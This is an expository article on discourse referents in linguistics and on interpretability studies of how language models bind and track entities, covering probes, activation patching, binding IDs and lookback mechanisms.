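# How language models create and keep discourse referents, and why named entities can be used to manipulate them

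## What a discourse referent is, and how researchers look for one inside a model

A discourse referent is the entry a reader or listener creates when a text introduces something, so that later words can refer back to it. After "Ana has a boat", the phrases "it", "the boat" and "Ana's boat" can all refer to the boat. Linguists developed the idea in the late 1960s, partly by imagining a machine that reads text. Large language models do read text, but nobody built such entries into them, so the question is whether they create and keep them anyway. If they do, an entry that carries the name of a person, company or product (a named entity) might last longer than one without a name. That would matter to anyone who wants to use names to mislead a model, or to prevent this.

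The running example is "Ana has a boat. Ben has no car. It is blue." Readers take "it" to refer to the boat because the text introduces no car that "it" could refer to, even though "car" is the more recent noun and cars are blue as often as boats are.

### Karttunen's text-reading machine

The linguist Lauri Karttunen, in *Discourse Referents* (1969), asked what a machine would need in order to read a text and answer questions about it. At the least, it would have to build a file with a record for every individual in the text, and add to each record whatever the text says about that individual. The hard part is knowing when to open a new record. Proper names are easy, since the machine can open a record whenever a new name appears. An indefinite noun phrase, such as "a car", only sometimes introduces an individual. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but not "Bill doesn't have a car",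 because the second sentence introduces no car for "it" to refer to.

Karttunen used the term "discourse referent" in *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?* (1968). The 1969 paper defines it by saying that an indefinite noun phrase establishes a discourse referent if and only if it justifies a later pronoun or definite noun phrase that refers to the same thing. The thing need not exist in the world. "Bill saw a unicorn" can be followed by "The unicorn had a gold mane," but "Bill didn't see a unicorn" cannot.

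The definition also covers only which continuations a text permits, not what happens inside the reader. A system could get all of those continuations right without keeping anything like a record. Good answers from a language model therefore can't show on their own whether it keeps one, which is why much of the evidence comes from examining the model's internals.

According to Karttunen, a phrase like "a car" establishes a lasting referent only if the speaker asserts, implies or presupposes that the clause introducing it is true, and the phrase doesn't depend on a word like "every". Checking for "not" isn't enough to tell whether a sentence meets these conditions, because the verb also matters. "John managed to find an apartment" establishes a referent for "an apartment", but "John didn't manage to find an apartment" doesn't. With "fail", the pattern is reversed. "John failed to find an answer"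 establishes no referent, while "John didn't fail to find an answer" does, since the two negatives cancel. "Bill didn't realize that he had a dime" also establishes a referent despite the "not", because "realize" presupposes that he had a dime.

Some sentences can be read either as introducing a referent or as not introducing one. "Bill didn't see a misprint" can mean that Bill saw no misprints, which leaves nothing for a later "it" to refer to. It can also mean that Bill overlooked a particular misprint, and then it makes sense to ask, "Can you find it?" Karttunen explains the difference by scope, meaning whether "there is a misprint" belongs inside or outside the negation.

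### File cards and boxes

Irene Heim's 1982 dissertation turned the file into a theory of meaning called file change semantics. *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse* (Fraurud, 1990) quotes its rule that for an indefinite, the listener should "start a new card", and for a definite, which includes pronouns, update a suitable old one. After "Ana has a boat", the file has a card for Ana and a card for the boat, and both record that Ana has the boat. "Ben has no car" adds a card for Ben. The car's card lasts only while the listener works out what the sentence rules out, so nothing can be added to it later. If the next sentence is "It is blue", the listener adds "is blue" to the boat's card.

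On this account, the meaning of a sentence is how it changes the file. Barbara Partee (2015) lists this idea, called "context-change potential", among those the dissertation introduced. One consequence, seen in *Heim (1982)*, a version of the theory written for the proof checker Lean, is that a sentence is undefined rather than false if it contains a definite with no familiar card to update. If a text consisted only of "Ben has no car. It is blue", the second sentence would be neither true nor false.

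The card rule is too simple for real text, where definites often have no earlier mention. Fraurud objects that theorists tend to treat these cases as secondary, or even as deviations. A speaker can say "Pedro's sister" to listeners who didn't know Pedro had a sister, and they add a new card for her, which linguists call accommodation. This rarely works for pronouns, because "she" tells the listener so little about the person it refers to.

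Hans Kamp developed a very similar theory independently in the early 1980s. In Kamp's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) lays it out, a hearer builds a discourse representation structure as the text unfolds. The structure has two parts, a set of discourse referents and a set of conditions on them. For the first two sentences of the running example it looks like this:

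```
+--------------------------------------+
|  x   y   z                           |
|--------------------------------------|
|  Ana(x)    boat(y)    has(x, y)      |
|  Ben(z)                              |
|        +--------------------------+  |
|  NOT   |  w                       |  |
|        |--------------------------|  |
|        |  car(w)    has(z, w)     |  |
|        +--------------------------+  |
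+--------------------------------------+
```

The letters x, y and z stand for Ana, the boat and Ben. The car, w, is in its own inner box, with a negation in front. "It is blue" starts as a separate structure containing a new referent u, the condition blue(u), and a mark that u needs an antecedent. The hearer merges this with the outer box and then looks for an earlier referent to equate with u.

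Under the accessibility rule, a pronoun may link only to a referent in its own box or in a box that is accessible from there. The boxes around a negated box are accessible from inside it, but the negated box is not accessible from outside. Since u is in the outer box, it can link to x, y or z but not to w. English does not normally use "it" for Ana or Ben, which leaves the boat, so the hearer adds u = y.

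In a conditional such as "If Ben has a car, it is blue", the "if" part and the "then" part each get an inner box. The first box is accessible from the second, so "it" can refer to the car. A following sentence such as "It is fast" is outside both boxes, so its "it" cannot refer to the car. "Every" creates the same two-box structure, which explains how "it" can refer to the donkey in "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it", a sentence that had troubled logicians since the Middle Ages.

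Accessibility follows from the truth conditions, so Kamp did not have to add it as an extra rule. A structure is true if some assignment of individuals to its referents makes all its conditions hold. A negated box holds if no extension of that assignment makes the contents of the box true. So if "Ben has no car" is true, no value of w makes the contents of the box true, and "it" has no value to take from w.

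The discourse referents a text makes available also depend on its wording. Kamp, van Genabith and Reyle, in *Discourse Representation Theory*, compare "A delegate arrived" with "It is not the case that every delegate failed to arrive". The two are true in the same circumstances, but only the first allows "She registered" as a continuation. Kamp gives another example with "Fred owns a car" and "Fred is a car owner". After the second, "It is in the repair shop" sounds wrong. Pairs like these are useful for testing a model because a system that stored only the facts of a text, and not how they were worded, would have no basis for treating the two sentences differently.

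The accessibility rule has counterexamples. In *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, Zeevat gives the example "Bill does not have a car. He does not have a place for it." Most people would accept this, although the rule forbids it. Another example is "Every chess set comes with an extra pawn. It is taped to the box." Zeevat would replace the boxes with a system of file cards in which one card can depend on another, as each pawn's card depends on a chess set's. A model that accepts a pronoun where the rule excludes it has therefore not necessarily made a mistake, so a fair test needs sentences on which human readers agree.

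### Referents with a short life

Some referents, which Karttunen called short-term referents, exist for only part of a text. "You must write a letter to your parents and mail the letter right away" is fine, but "They are expecting the letter" cannot follow, because no letter exists yet. Later sentences can still refer to the letter if they also say what must happen, for example that it has to go by airmail. Similarly, "Ben wants a car" can be followed by "It must be blue" but not by "It is blue", unless Ben has a particular car in mind.

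A referent introduced in a supposition lasts only as long as the supposition does. After "I wish Mary had a car", a speaker can add that she would take people to work in it, but can't add "I will drive it". Karttunen writes of such referents that "when the illusion is broken, they cease to exist". Words like "every" and "always" can also keep a referent available. After "Harvey courts a girl at every convention", which may mean a different girl each time, the next sentence can be "She always comes to the banquet with him". But if the next sentence is "She is very pretty", without "always" or "usually", the girl has to be the same one at every convention.

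Karttunen's machine would need two more abilities. First, it must sometimes set up a record and then withdraw it. In "I don't believe that Mary had a baby and named her Sue", the machine needs a record of a baby to interpret "her", but the sentence as a whole implies that there is no baby. Second, it must keep track of whose beliefs or claims a record belongs to. If Bill says he saw a lion on the street, later sentences about what Bill claims can mention the lion, even though the speaker may not believe there was one. A complete record therefore includes both facts about a thing and its status, such as real, supposed, wanted, or part of somebody else's story.

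### What a transformer has to work with

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have no card index. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The running example has about fourteen tokens. Each token starts as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

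Every layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For position i and layer n it amounts to:

new vector(i, n) = old vector(i, n−1) + what attention brings in + what the feed-forward step adds

The feed-forward step works on each position separately, while attention moves information from one position to another. At the position of "it", for instance, a layer computes a "query" vector and compares this vector with a "key" vector at every position up to and including that one. Closer matches get greater weights, and the weights add up to one. The position of "it" then receives the weighted sum of the "value" vectors from all these positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

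In models that write text, attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the vector at "boat" can use "Ana has a" but nothing that follows. (In some older models, such as BERT, attention works in both directions, so findings about them may not carry over.) In "Ben has no car", the word "no" comes before "car", so the vector at "car" can already record that the car does not exist. But if the text says "Ben has a car" and adds three sentences later that this was a lie, the vectors at "car" cannot change. Karttunen's machine could delete the record, whereas a transformer can only add information at later positions that changes what attention takes from the earlier ones.

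Another difference is that a human listener cannot hear a sentence again, while a transformer can still use the vectors for all the preceding text in its context window. When the model reaches "it", it could find the boat by going back to the word "boat", without having prepared anything in advance. It is therefore quite possible for a model to do well on pronouns without keeping a standing record of the boat.

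A model's weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they are the same for every text. Its activations are the vectors it computes for the text at hand. A model could have the fact that boats float in its weights, but the fact that Ana has a boat can only be in its activations, because Ana and her boat first appeared in this text. The two sources are harder to separate when the name is famous. A correct answer about Napoleon might come from the text, from what the model learned in training, or from some mixture.

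### Probes and patches

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model represents that Ana's boat is available for "it" and Ben's car is not. They write a few thousand short texts that mention a car, only half of which introduce one that a later pronoun could refer to. They run the model on each text and save the vector at, say, the full stop after "car" in layer 15. Then they fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the vector's numbers with a cut-off, that sorts the vectors into the two groups. If the formula also sorts new texts correctly, the information is present in that layer at that position.

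That result is weaker than it sounds, because the probe may have detected something simpler than its makers intended, such as whether the word "no" occurred. Karttunen's sentences can help test for this. A probe that detects referents should accept "didn't fail to find an answer" and reject "failed to find an answer", even though the first has more negative words. A powerful probe may also compute the property from other information in the vector, which is one reason researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with probes trained on scrambled labels.

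Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the vector. A vector of several thousand numbers can contain a lot of information that no later layer uses, and the model may never perform the computation that the probe uses to extract it.

To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene. In activation patching they copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes. Take two texts of the same length:

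- "Ana has a boat. Ben has no car. It is blue. The blue thing is the"
- "Ana has no boat. Ben has a car. It is blue. The blue thing is the"

A competent model continues the first text with "boat" and the second with "car". The experimenter runs the second text and saves its vectors, then reruns the first text, replacing the vector at one position and layer with the corresponding vector from the second run. If the answer moves from "boat" towards "car", the copied vector contained something that the answer depends on. Repeating this for every position and layer shows where copying a vector changes the answer. A strong effect at "It" in the middle layers would suggest that the model has resolved the pronoun by then. If the effect stayed at "boat" and "car" until the last words, that would fit better with a model that retrieves the referent only when it has to answer.

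Patching a whole vector copies everything in it, so a changed answer shows where the relevant information is but not what form it takes. Experimenters therefore often change only one direction within the vector, sometimes one that a probe has already found. Patching may also produce a combination of activations that no real text would produce. An unchanged answer does not prove that a vector is irrelevant, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

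Researchers have used both methods, along with behavioral tests, and their results point towards three views of what a model holds. On the record view, the model builds a representation of each entity as it reads, much like one of Heim's cards, and updates it when the text adds information. On the look-up view, the model marks the words of the text so that it can find the right ones later, and puts together an answer about an entity only when one is needed. On the stored-knowledge view, the model responds to a name mainly by retrieving what it learned about the bearer in training, and the present text adds comparatively little.

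## The view that models keep a record of each entity

If a model keeps a record of each entity, its activations should contain the entity's current state, including facts that the text only implies. Suppose a chest contains only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key". A reader knows that the chest is now empty. A probe should be able to decode "empty" from the model's record of the chest, and changing that record should change what the model writes next.

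### Entity states in BART and T5

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested both predictions on BART and T5, older transformers in which an encoder reads the text and a decoder writes a continuation. They trained the models on texts about two kinds of small world. An Alchemy text lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green", and so on) and continues with instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A TextWorld text comes from a computer game in which a player opens containers, picks up objects and unlocks doors. The models learned only to predict how such texts continue, and never received a list of what each beaker or chest contained after each step.

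The researchers then froze the encoder and trained linear probes on its vectors. In Alchemy, a probe predicted what a beaker contained at the end of the text from the vectors for the words that describe the beaker at the start. In TextWorld, a probe averaged the vectors from every mention of an object and classified statements about the object, such as "the chest is open", as true, false or unknown.

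In TextWorld, the probes got every statement right for 95.2% of entities in BART and 96.9% in T5, compared with 74.5% for probes on untrained networks and 81.8% for always guessing the most common state. The result was less clear in Alchemy, where the probes were right for about 75% of beakers, compared with 64.9% on untrained networks and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. Even in T5, the probes recovered every fact for only 53.8% of whole TextWorld states and 14.3% of whole Alchemy states. Most of what they recovered came from general pretraining, since probes on a T5 model with no training on these worlds were still right for 94.3% of entities in TextWorld and 74.1% in Alchemy.

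In Alchemy, probes found the information about a beaker in the words describing that beaker, especially the color word. Probes on words describing other beakers did hardly better than guessing. In TextWorld, probes worked best on the last mention of an object. On T5, they recovered 58.6% of complete states from last mentions and 51.5% from first mentions, as one would expect if the model updates an object's card as the story goes on. Probes could also recover a relation from mentions of either entity. For example, mentions of the key alone were enough to tell that the key was in the chest, much as Heim's file records on both Ana's card and the boat's card that Ana has the boat.

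In another TextWorld test, the probe had to read facts about one object, such as the chest, from mentions of a different object chosen at random, such as "old key". Its accuracy in T5 was 93.2%, compared with 94.6% when it read from mentions of the object itself. So TextWorld gives little evidence of separate cards, though Alchemy does.

To find out whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other to drain the second. In the encoder's vectors for the first text, they replaced the part describing the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. If the vectors for each beaker record its state, the combination represents both beakers as empty, although neither text describes them that way. The decoder should then avoid instructions that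 need liquid from either one. The edit raised the share of instructions that made sense with both beakers empty from 37.9% to 75.4% in T5, and from 20.4% to 57.7% in BART.

The comparison with Heim comes from a slide titled "Language models as file cards" in Andreas's talk on *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. The previous slide shows two facts about a door, that it is locked and that it leads east, and then shows that it is no longer locked after the player opens it. The paper itself compares the models' representations to the simplest parts of discourse representation theory. Andreas listed the theory's harder parts as still missing, including conditionals, counterfactuals and quantifiers, as in "There are twenty-three reindeer; most of them have red noses".

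These results may not carry over to most current models, which process text left to right. The encoders of BART and T5 use attention in both directions, so the vectors at "the second beaker has 2 red" can contain information from a later instruction. A left-to-right model would have to store the updated state at a later position.

### Binding IDs

A model that keeps a record of each entity also has to attach each fact to the right record. If it reads "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." it has to link Alice to France and Bob to Thailand. This is called the binding problem, and as with Ana's boat, the model has to solve it in its activations.

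Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied left-to-right models, mainly LLaMA-30B from Meta. Their main task, CAPITALS, uses pairs of sentences like the two above and then asks, for example, which city Bob lives in. The model has to answer "Bangkok", so it must both find the right country and remember its capital. They propose that it does this in four steps:

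1. The model gives each pair of entity and attribute an abstract tag, the binding ID, which is the same whatever the name and country are. The first pair gets tag 0 and the second gets tag 1.
2. The activations at the entity's name encode the name and the tag, here "Alice" with 0 and "Bob" with 1.
3. The activations at the attribute encode the attribute and the same tag, here "France" with 0 and "Thailand" with 1.
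4. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the attribute with Bob's tag.

The proposal makes two predictions. One is factorizability, which means that one piece can be replaced without disturbing the others. Suppose another text says that Carol lives in the capital city of Italy, and that Carol and Italy are the first pair in that text, as Alice and France are in theirs. Copying the activations at "Italy" over those at "France" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Rome. The copied activations should carry "Italy" and "first pair" but nothing about Carol. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern for countries and for names. When they replaced both the name and the country of a pair, the model could answer questions about the new person, and its answers about the old person were close to uniform guesses.

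The other prediction is position independence, meaning that if the model matches tags, it shouldn't matter where in the text the tagged activations are. LLaMA models add position information inside each attention step, so an experimenter can make a vector appear to be somewhere else without changing the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favored whichever country appeared later, no matter whom the question was about. The test changes only the apparent positions of vectors the model has already computed, so the tag itself could still record which pair came first. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger later found in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that models combine several mechanisms, including a positional one.

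### Swapping the tags

The simplest way for a transformer to store a tag would be to add it to the rest of the vector. Feng and Steinhardt write this as:

```
entity e with tag k:      Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
attribute a with tag k:   Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)
```

Here f stands for the content and b for the tag. The vectors for Bob and Thailand would be f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) and f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1). The entity's tag and the attribute's tag are different vectors, so "the same tag" means a pair of vectors that the model matches to each other.

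We can't observe b directly, but we can estimate the difference between two tags. If we subtract the first country's vector from the second country's and average over 500 samples, the countries cancel out, leaving b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags without changing the countries. The same procedure works for names.

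The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it fits the original text. The measure corrects for the model's general preference for some answers over others.

| Tags swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
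| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

After the edit, the model was wrong almost every time, because it gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. If the edit had only damaged the vectors, the model would have guessed between the two countries and been right about half the time. Swapping both sets of tags made the original pairs match again, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit.

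This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, and it also holds for a harder task given to LLaMA-65B. The text says where Elizabeth lives, and the question adds that "The person living in Paris likes tan". To say what color Elizabeth likes, the model has to go from Elizabeth to France, to Paris and then to tan. Accuracy fell when one set of tags was swapped (from 0.73 to 0.79 down to 0.24 to 0.28) and recovered when both were swapped (0.71 to 0.77), so the model was using the edited pairings in its reasoning.

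Tags from one task also worked in others. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from CAPITALS texts with three people, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then put in tags from a different task. Tags from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for CAPITALS' own tags. Each name in those sentences is far from its country, so the tags can't simply mark words in the same clause. Tags from a task about who likes which food gave 0.80, tags from a task about colored shapes gave 0.71, and tags from short biographies gave only 0.47. The effect appeared in every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and it grew stronger with size.

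The distance between tags also matters. In LLaMA-13B, mixtures of known tags often worked as new tags, but the model confused the two pairs if their tags were too close. Feng and Steinhardt guessed that certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own queries and keys, compare the tags. Later work supports this. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies features for an entity's order and features for its wording in the queries and keys of attention heads. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) changed the tag in the queries of a few heads in Gemma2-9B. In 47% of cases, a head's attention then switched to the words with the other tag. When they changed the matching keys as well, this fell to 12%, not far above the 6% for a random direction.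 The effect was much weaker in Gemma3-12B, and in two Llama models the tag showed up mainly in the keys.

### An exception, direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt also found a multiple-choice task in which binding IDs don't explain the result. The options come first, for instance "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review that the model has to classify by letter. LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task in this format, so they used Tulu-13B, which had further training on instructions.

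They copied activations from a text in which the letters were swapped. Replacing only the activations at the end of an option word and at the white space after it was enough to reverse the model's answers almost completely. On the binding ID account, this shouldn't have happened, because those positions would contain only the option and its tag, which were the same in both texts. So the activations at the option word must have contained its letter too.

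They call this direct binding. It is closer to a record than a binding ID is, because one place in the text holds both the entity and the fact about it, and the model doesn't need to match tags. The finding comes from one task and one model, so it's hard to say how common direct binding is.

### A grid of entities and relations

In most of these experiments each entity has a single attribute, whereas a useful card would hold several facts and keep them distinct. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer texts with three entities and up to four facts about each. One of their texts is about three products and their countries, which they arrange like this:

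| | 1: manufactured in | 2: designed in | 3: exported to | 4: banned in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boot | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| 2: radio | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| 3: chair | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

The model reads only a short story about the products, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from the facts in the table. Each country has an address made up of an entity number and a relation number, which follow the order in which the text introduces the entities and relations. Brazil's address, for example, is [2, 2]. This scheme builds on earlier evidence for ordering IDs, which mark whether something came first, second or third.

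Dai and colleagues looked for the addresses in Llama3-8B-Instruct by applying partial least squares to the vectors at each country's name in layer 15 of 32. This method searches for the few directions along which the vectors vary most closely with chosen labels, here the two numbers. Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. Plotted along the top two directions, the vectors formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other. The researchers call each position in the grid a cell. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, from about 10 to 20, and the results were similar in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

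Because the twelve facts came in a regular order, a probe might have been measuring only how far into the text each country appears. Dai and colleagues therefore changed the order of the facts, left some out, and wrote stories that go back and forth between the products. The addresses remained readable, and directions from the reordered or shortened texts still predicted the addresses in the original texts fairly well. The relation number also reflects meaning as well as order. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", ended up closer together than those with different meanings, such as "serves as" and "hates being".

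They then tested whether the model uses the grid. If asked directly where the designers of the radio were, the model could copy the answer from a similar phrase in the story, so they used analogies, such as "given like boot to Jordan, radio to?" The model has to infer the relation "designed in" from the first half, apply it to "radio", and answer "Brazil". The researchers moved the vector of a word like "Brazil" around the grid, and the model was most likely to answer with that word when the vector was in its own cell. In some texts, neighboring cells overlapped too much to separate in two dimensions.

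Shifting the example in the question had a more specific effect. Changing the relation number of "Jordan" from 2 to 3 should turn the question into one about exports, whose answer is "France". These shifts made the original answer less likely and the predicted answer more likely. As a control, the researchers compared disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions, which reduced accuracy sharply, with disturbing them along random directions, which hardly affected it.

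It is less certain that all subjects share one grid. Directions from texts about products didn't carry over reliably to texts about other subjects, such as people's jobs. They did after Dai and colleagues added a correction vector for the change of subject, but the researchers computed this vector separately for each cell, so it may itself contain part of the address. For some pairs of subjects, the correction vector alone predicted the address better than the uncorrected activations did. The method also worked less well on real documents than on the artificial stories, and best on documents similar to those it was fitted to. Dai and colleagues also say they don't know what determines which things get an entity number, or how the numbers are assigned when something's role changes during the text, for example from an entity to an attribute.

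### Why a tag is less than a file

The swap experiments leave little doubt that these models store which entity goes with which attribute and use this information when they answer. A mental file does more than store such pairings. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies this idea from philosophy to AI, describes a file as something that collects information from a single object, lasts while its owner adds to it, and helps its owner reason about the object.

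Binding IDs don't require a model to collect the facts about an entity in one place. If a text mentions Alice's country, job and brother in three different places, all three could have tags that lead back to Alice without any single vector containing all three facts. The grid looks more like a card because it has a row for each entity, but researchers see that row when they plot many vectors, and each fact is still at its own word in the text.

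A tag also doesn't show that the model updates its record of an entity. Oh and Demberg gave models a text in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, followed by an instruction to swap the two and a question about one of the boxes. A reader who kept a record of each box would update both records at once. The four Gemma and Llama models seem to have left the original pairings in place. Copying activations from just after the swap instruction mainly affected the answer about one box, while copying them from the point where the model had to answer had a larger effect for every box. The models apparently stored information about the swap and used it to redirect the search when the question came. Li and colleagues did find updated states, but their models read in both directions and had extra training on the task. Models may also handle other kinds of change differently from a single swap.

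Finally, a card has to show whether the thing on it exists. In "Ana has a boat. Ben has no car", a tag could link Ben to "car" in the same way as it links Ana to "boat". The model would need another mark to stop a later "it" from referring to the car. None of these experiments included a phrase like "no car", so they don't show whether the models have such a mark.

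## The view that models look entities up only when asked

A model could answer questions about an entity correctly without building a description of it. It would only need to mark the words as it reads, for example with their order, and use the marks to find a fact when a question or a later word required it. Binding IDs fit this view at least as well as they fit the record view.

The two views differ on when a model updates its representation of an entity. Once the only key is taken out of the chest, a model that keeps records should represent the chest as empty straight away, while a model that looks things up would not compute this until it was needed.

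### Ordering IDs

Feng and Steinhardt left open what a binding ID consists of. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that it is mostly a number for the order in which things appear, which they call an ordering ID. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with an unfinished sentence like "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in that last sentence from 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors were ordered along one direction by the box's place in the list, whatever its letter.

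Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two it answered "map", the third object. The third step gave "map" again, and the fourth gave the fifth object. They explain that each place in the order covers a range of positions along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip the next. Across all their sets of texts, the number of steps roughly matched the place of the object that the edit favored.

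Boxes listed earlier also tend to appear earlier in the text, so the direction might have tracked word position rather than the order of the boxes. To check this, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifts every word in the list without changing the order. The length of the filler had almost no correlation with a vector's place along the direction, but the order of the boxes still correlated strongly with it.

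Another test distinguishes ordering IDs from binding IDs. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that boxes and objects appeared near each other without being related, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". A binding ID should disappear here, since the bell isn't in the box. But the IDs of boxes and objects still matched almost as well as before. The ID therefore seems to encode mainly the order in which things appear, and the model treats things with the same ID as belonging together. In a list with one object per box, this gives the same results as a true binding ID.

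A number of this kind helps a model find a word and does little else, as the look-up view requires. The results were similar in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. However, all the vectors came from the unfinished sentence at the end, so the study doesn't show how or when a model assigns numbers to things as it reads.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found ordering IDs in the body of the text too, and traced how a model uses them. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

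The researchers call the mechanism they found a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier word, where it sits next to the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later word, such as the last word of the question. The pointer shapes the later word's query, and the address shapes the earlier word's key. Because the query and key match, the later word attends to the earlier one and retrieves the payload.

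To answer the question about Carla, the model uses two lookbacks:

1. While reading the story, it numbers the characters, containers and drinks. At "coffee" it stores the numbers of Carla and the cup as an address, with "second drink" as the payload.
2. The question supplies pointers to Carla and the cup. They match the address at "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
3. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the drink with that number and brings back the word "coffee".

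The test of the last step uses two stories. In the original, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. The other story has new drinks and puts the characters and containers in the opposite order, and its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. If that vector contains the word "tea", the model should output "tea". If it contains only a pointer to the first drink, the model should output "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, which neither story would produce on its own.

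In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, both things happened at different depths. Copying the vector at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", and copying it after layer 56 made it answer "tea". So the model held the word's location until layer 52 and retrieved the word itself between layers 52 and 56. The addresses were at the drink words in layers 33 to 38. Each experiment used 80 cases, all stories that the model answered correctly. The researchers also ran the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

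Some stories add that Bob can see what Carla does. A reader who kept a file on each character would then add Carla's actions to Bob's file. The model seems to use another lookback instead. Changing the vectors of the sentence about who can see whom changed the model's answer only up to layer 23. From layer 31, changing the vectors of the question and answer had this effect instead. In the layers between, the researchers had to change both sets, which is expected if a pointer at the question must match an address in the earlier sentence. The model apparently adds Carla's actions to what Bob knows only when a question requires it.

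Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training would produce lookbacks. A model reads without knowing what comes next, so it can't work out the answer to every possible question, but it can put addresses next to information that is likely to matter.

### Three ways to find the right word

Ordering IDs work well in a story with two characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models also use two other methods. The experiments compare lists such as these:

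- List A: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea."
- List B: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea."

After list A, the researchers ask the model what Tim loves, and after list B, what Ann loves. They run the model on list B and save the vector at the last token, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. Then they copy that vector into the run on list A. The model's new answer shows what kind of pointer the vector contained.

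| Mechanism | What the copied vector points to | Answer from list A |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |

If the copied vector had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "pie" that is nearly the same thing as the answer. It exists because attention only goes backward. For the question "Who loves tea?", the model can't mark "Tim" with "tea", because "Tim" comes first. Instead it copies a pointer to "Tim" onto the later word "tea", and reads the pointer from there when it answers the question. To check that this is a pointer, the researchers changed list B so that its answer was "cod", a word that isn't in list A. Copying the vector then did not make the model output "cod", but copying it from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word,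 did.

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. With 20 pairs, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from pairs close to the right place, as if the model had only a rough estimate of the position. The other two mechanisms had more influence in the middle of the list. The lexical one mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive one when it asked for the first.

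A formula that combines all three gives each pair i a score:

```
score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ(P)²)  +  w_lex(L) · [i = L]  +  w_ref(R) · [i = R]
```

P, L and R are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers pick out, and the w's are weights fitted to the model's behavior. N is a bell curve centered on P, and its width σ depends on where P is in the list. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. So the positional pointer spreads its support over several neighboring pairs, while the other two pointers each support only one.

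For Gemma-2-2b on a task about musicians, the formula's predicted probabilities matched the model's with an average score of 0.95, where 1 means identical. The assumption that the model always goes to the exact place in the order scored only 0.44, worse than treating all pairs as equally likely (0.50). A bell curve without the other two mechanisms scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for.

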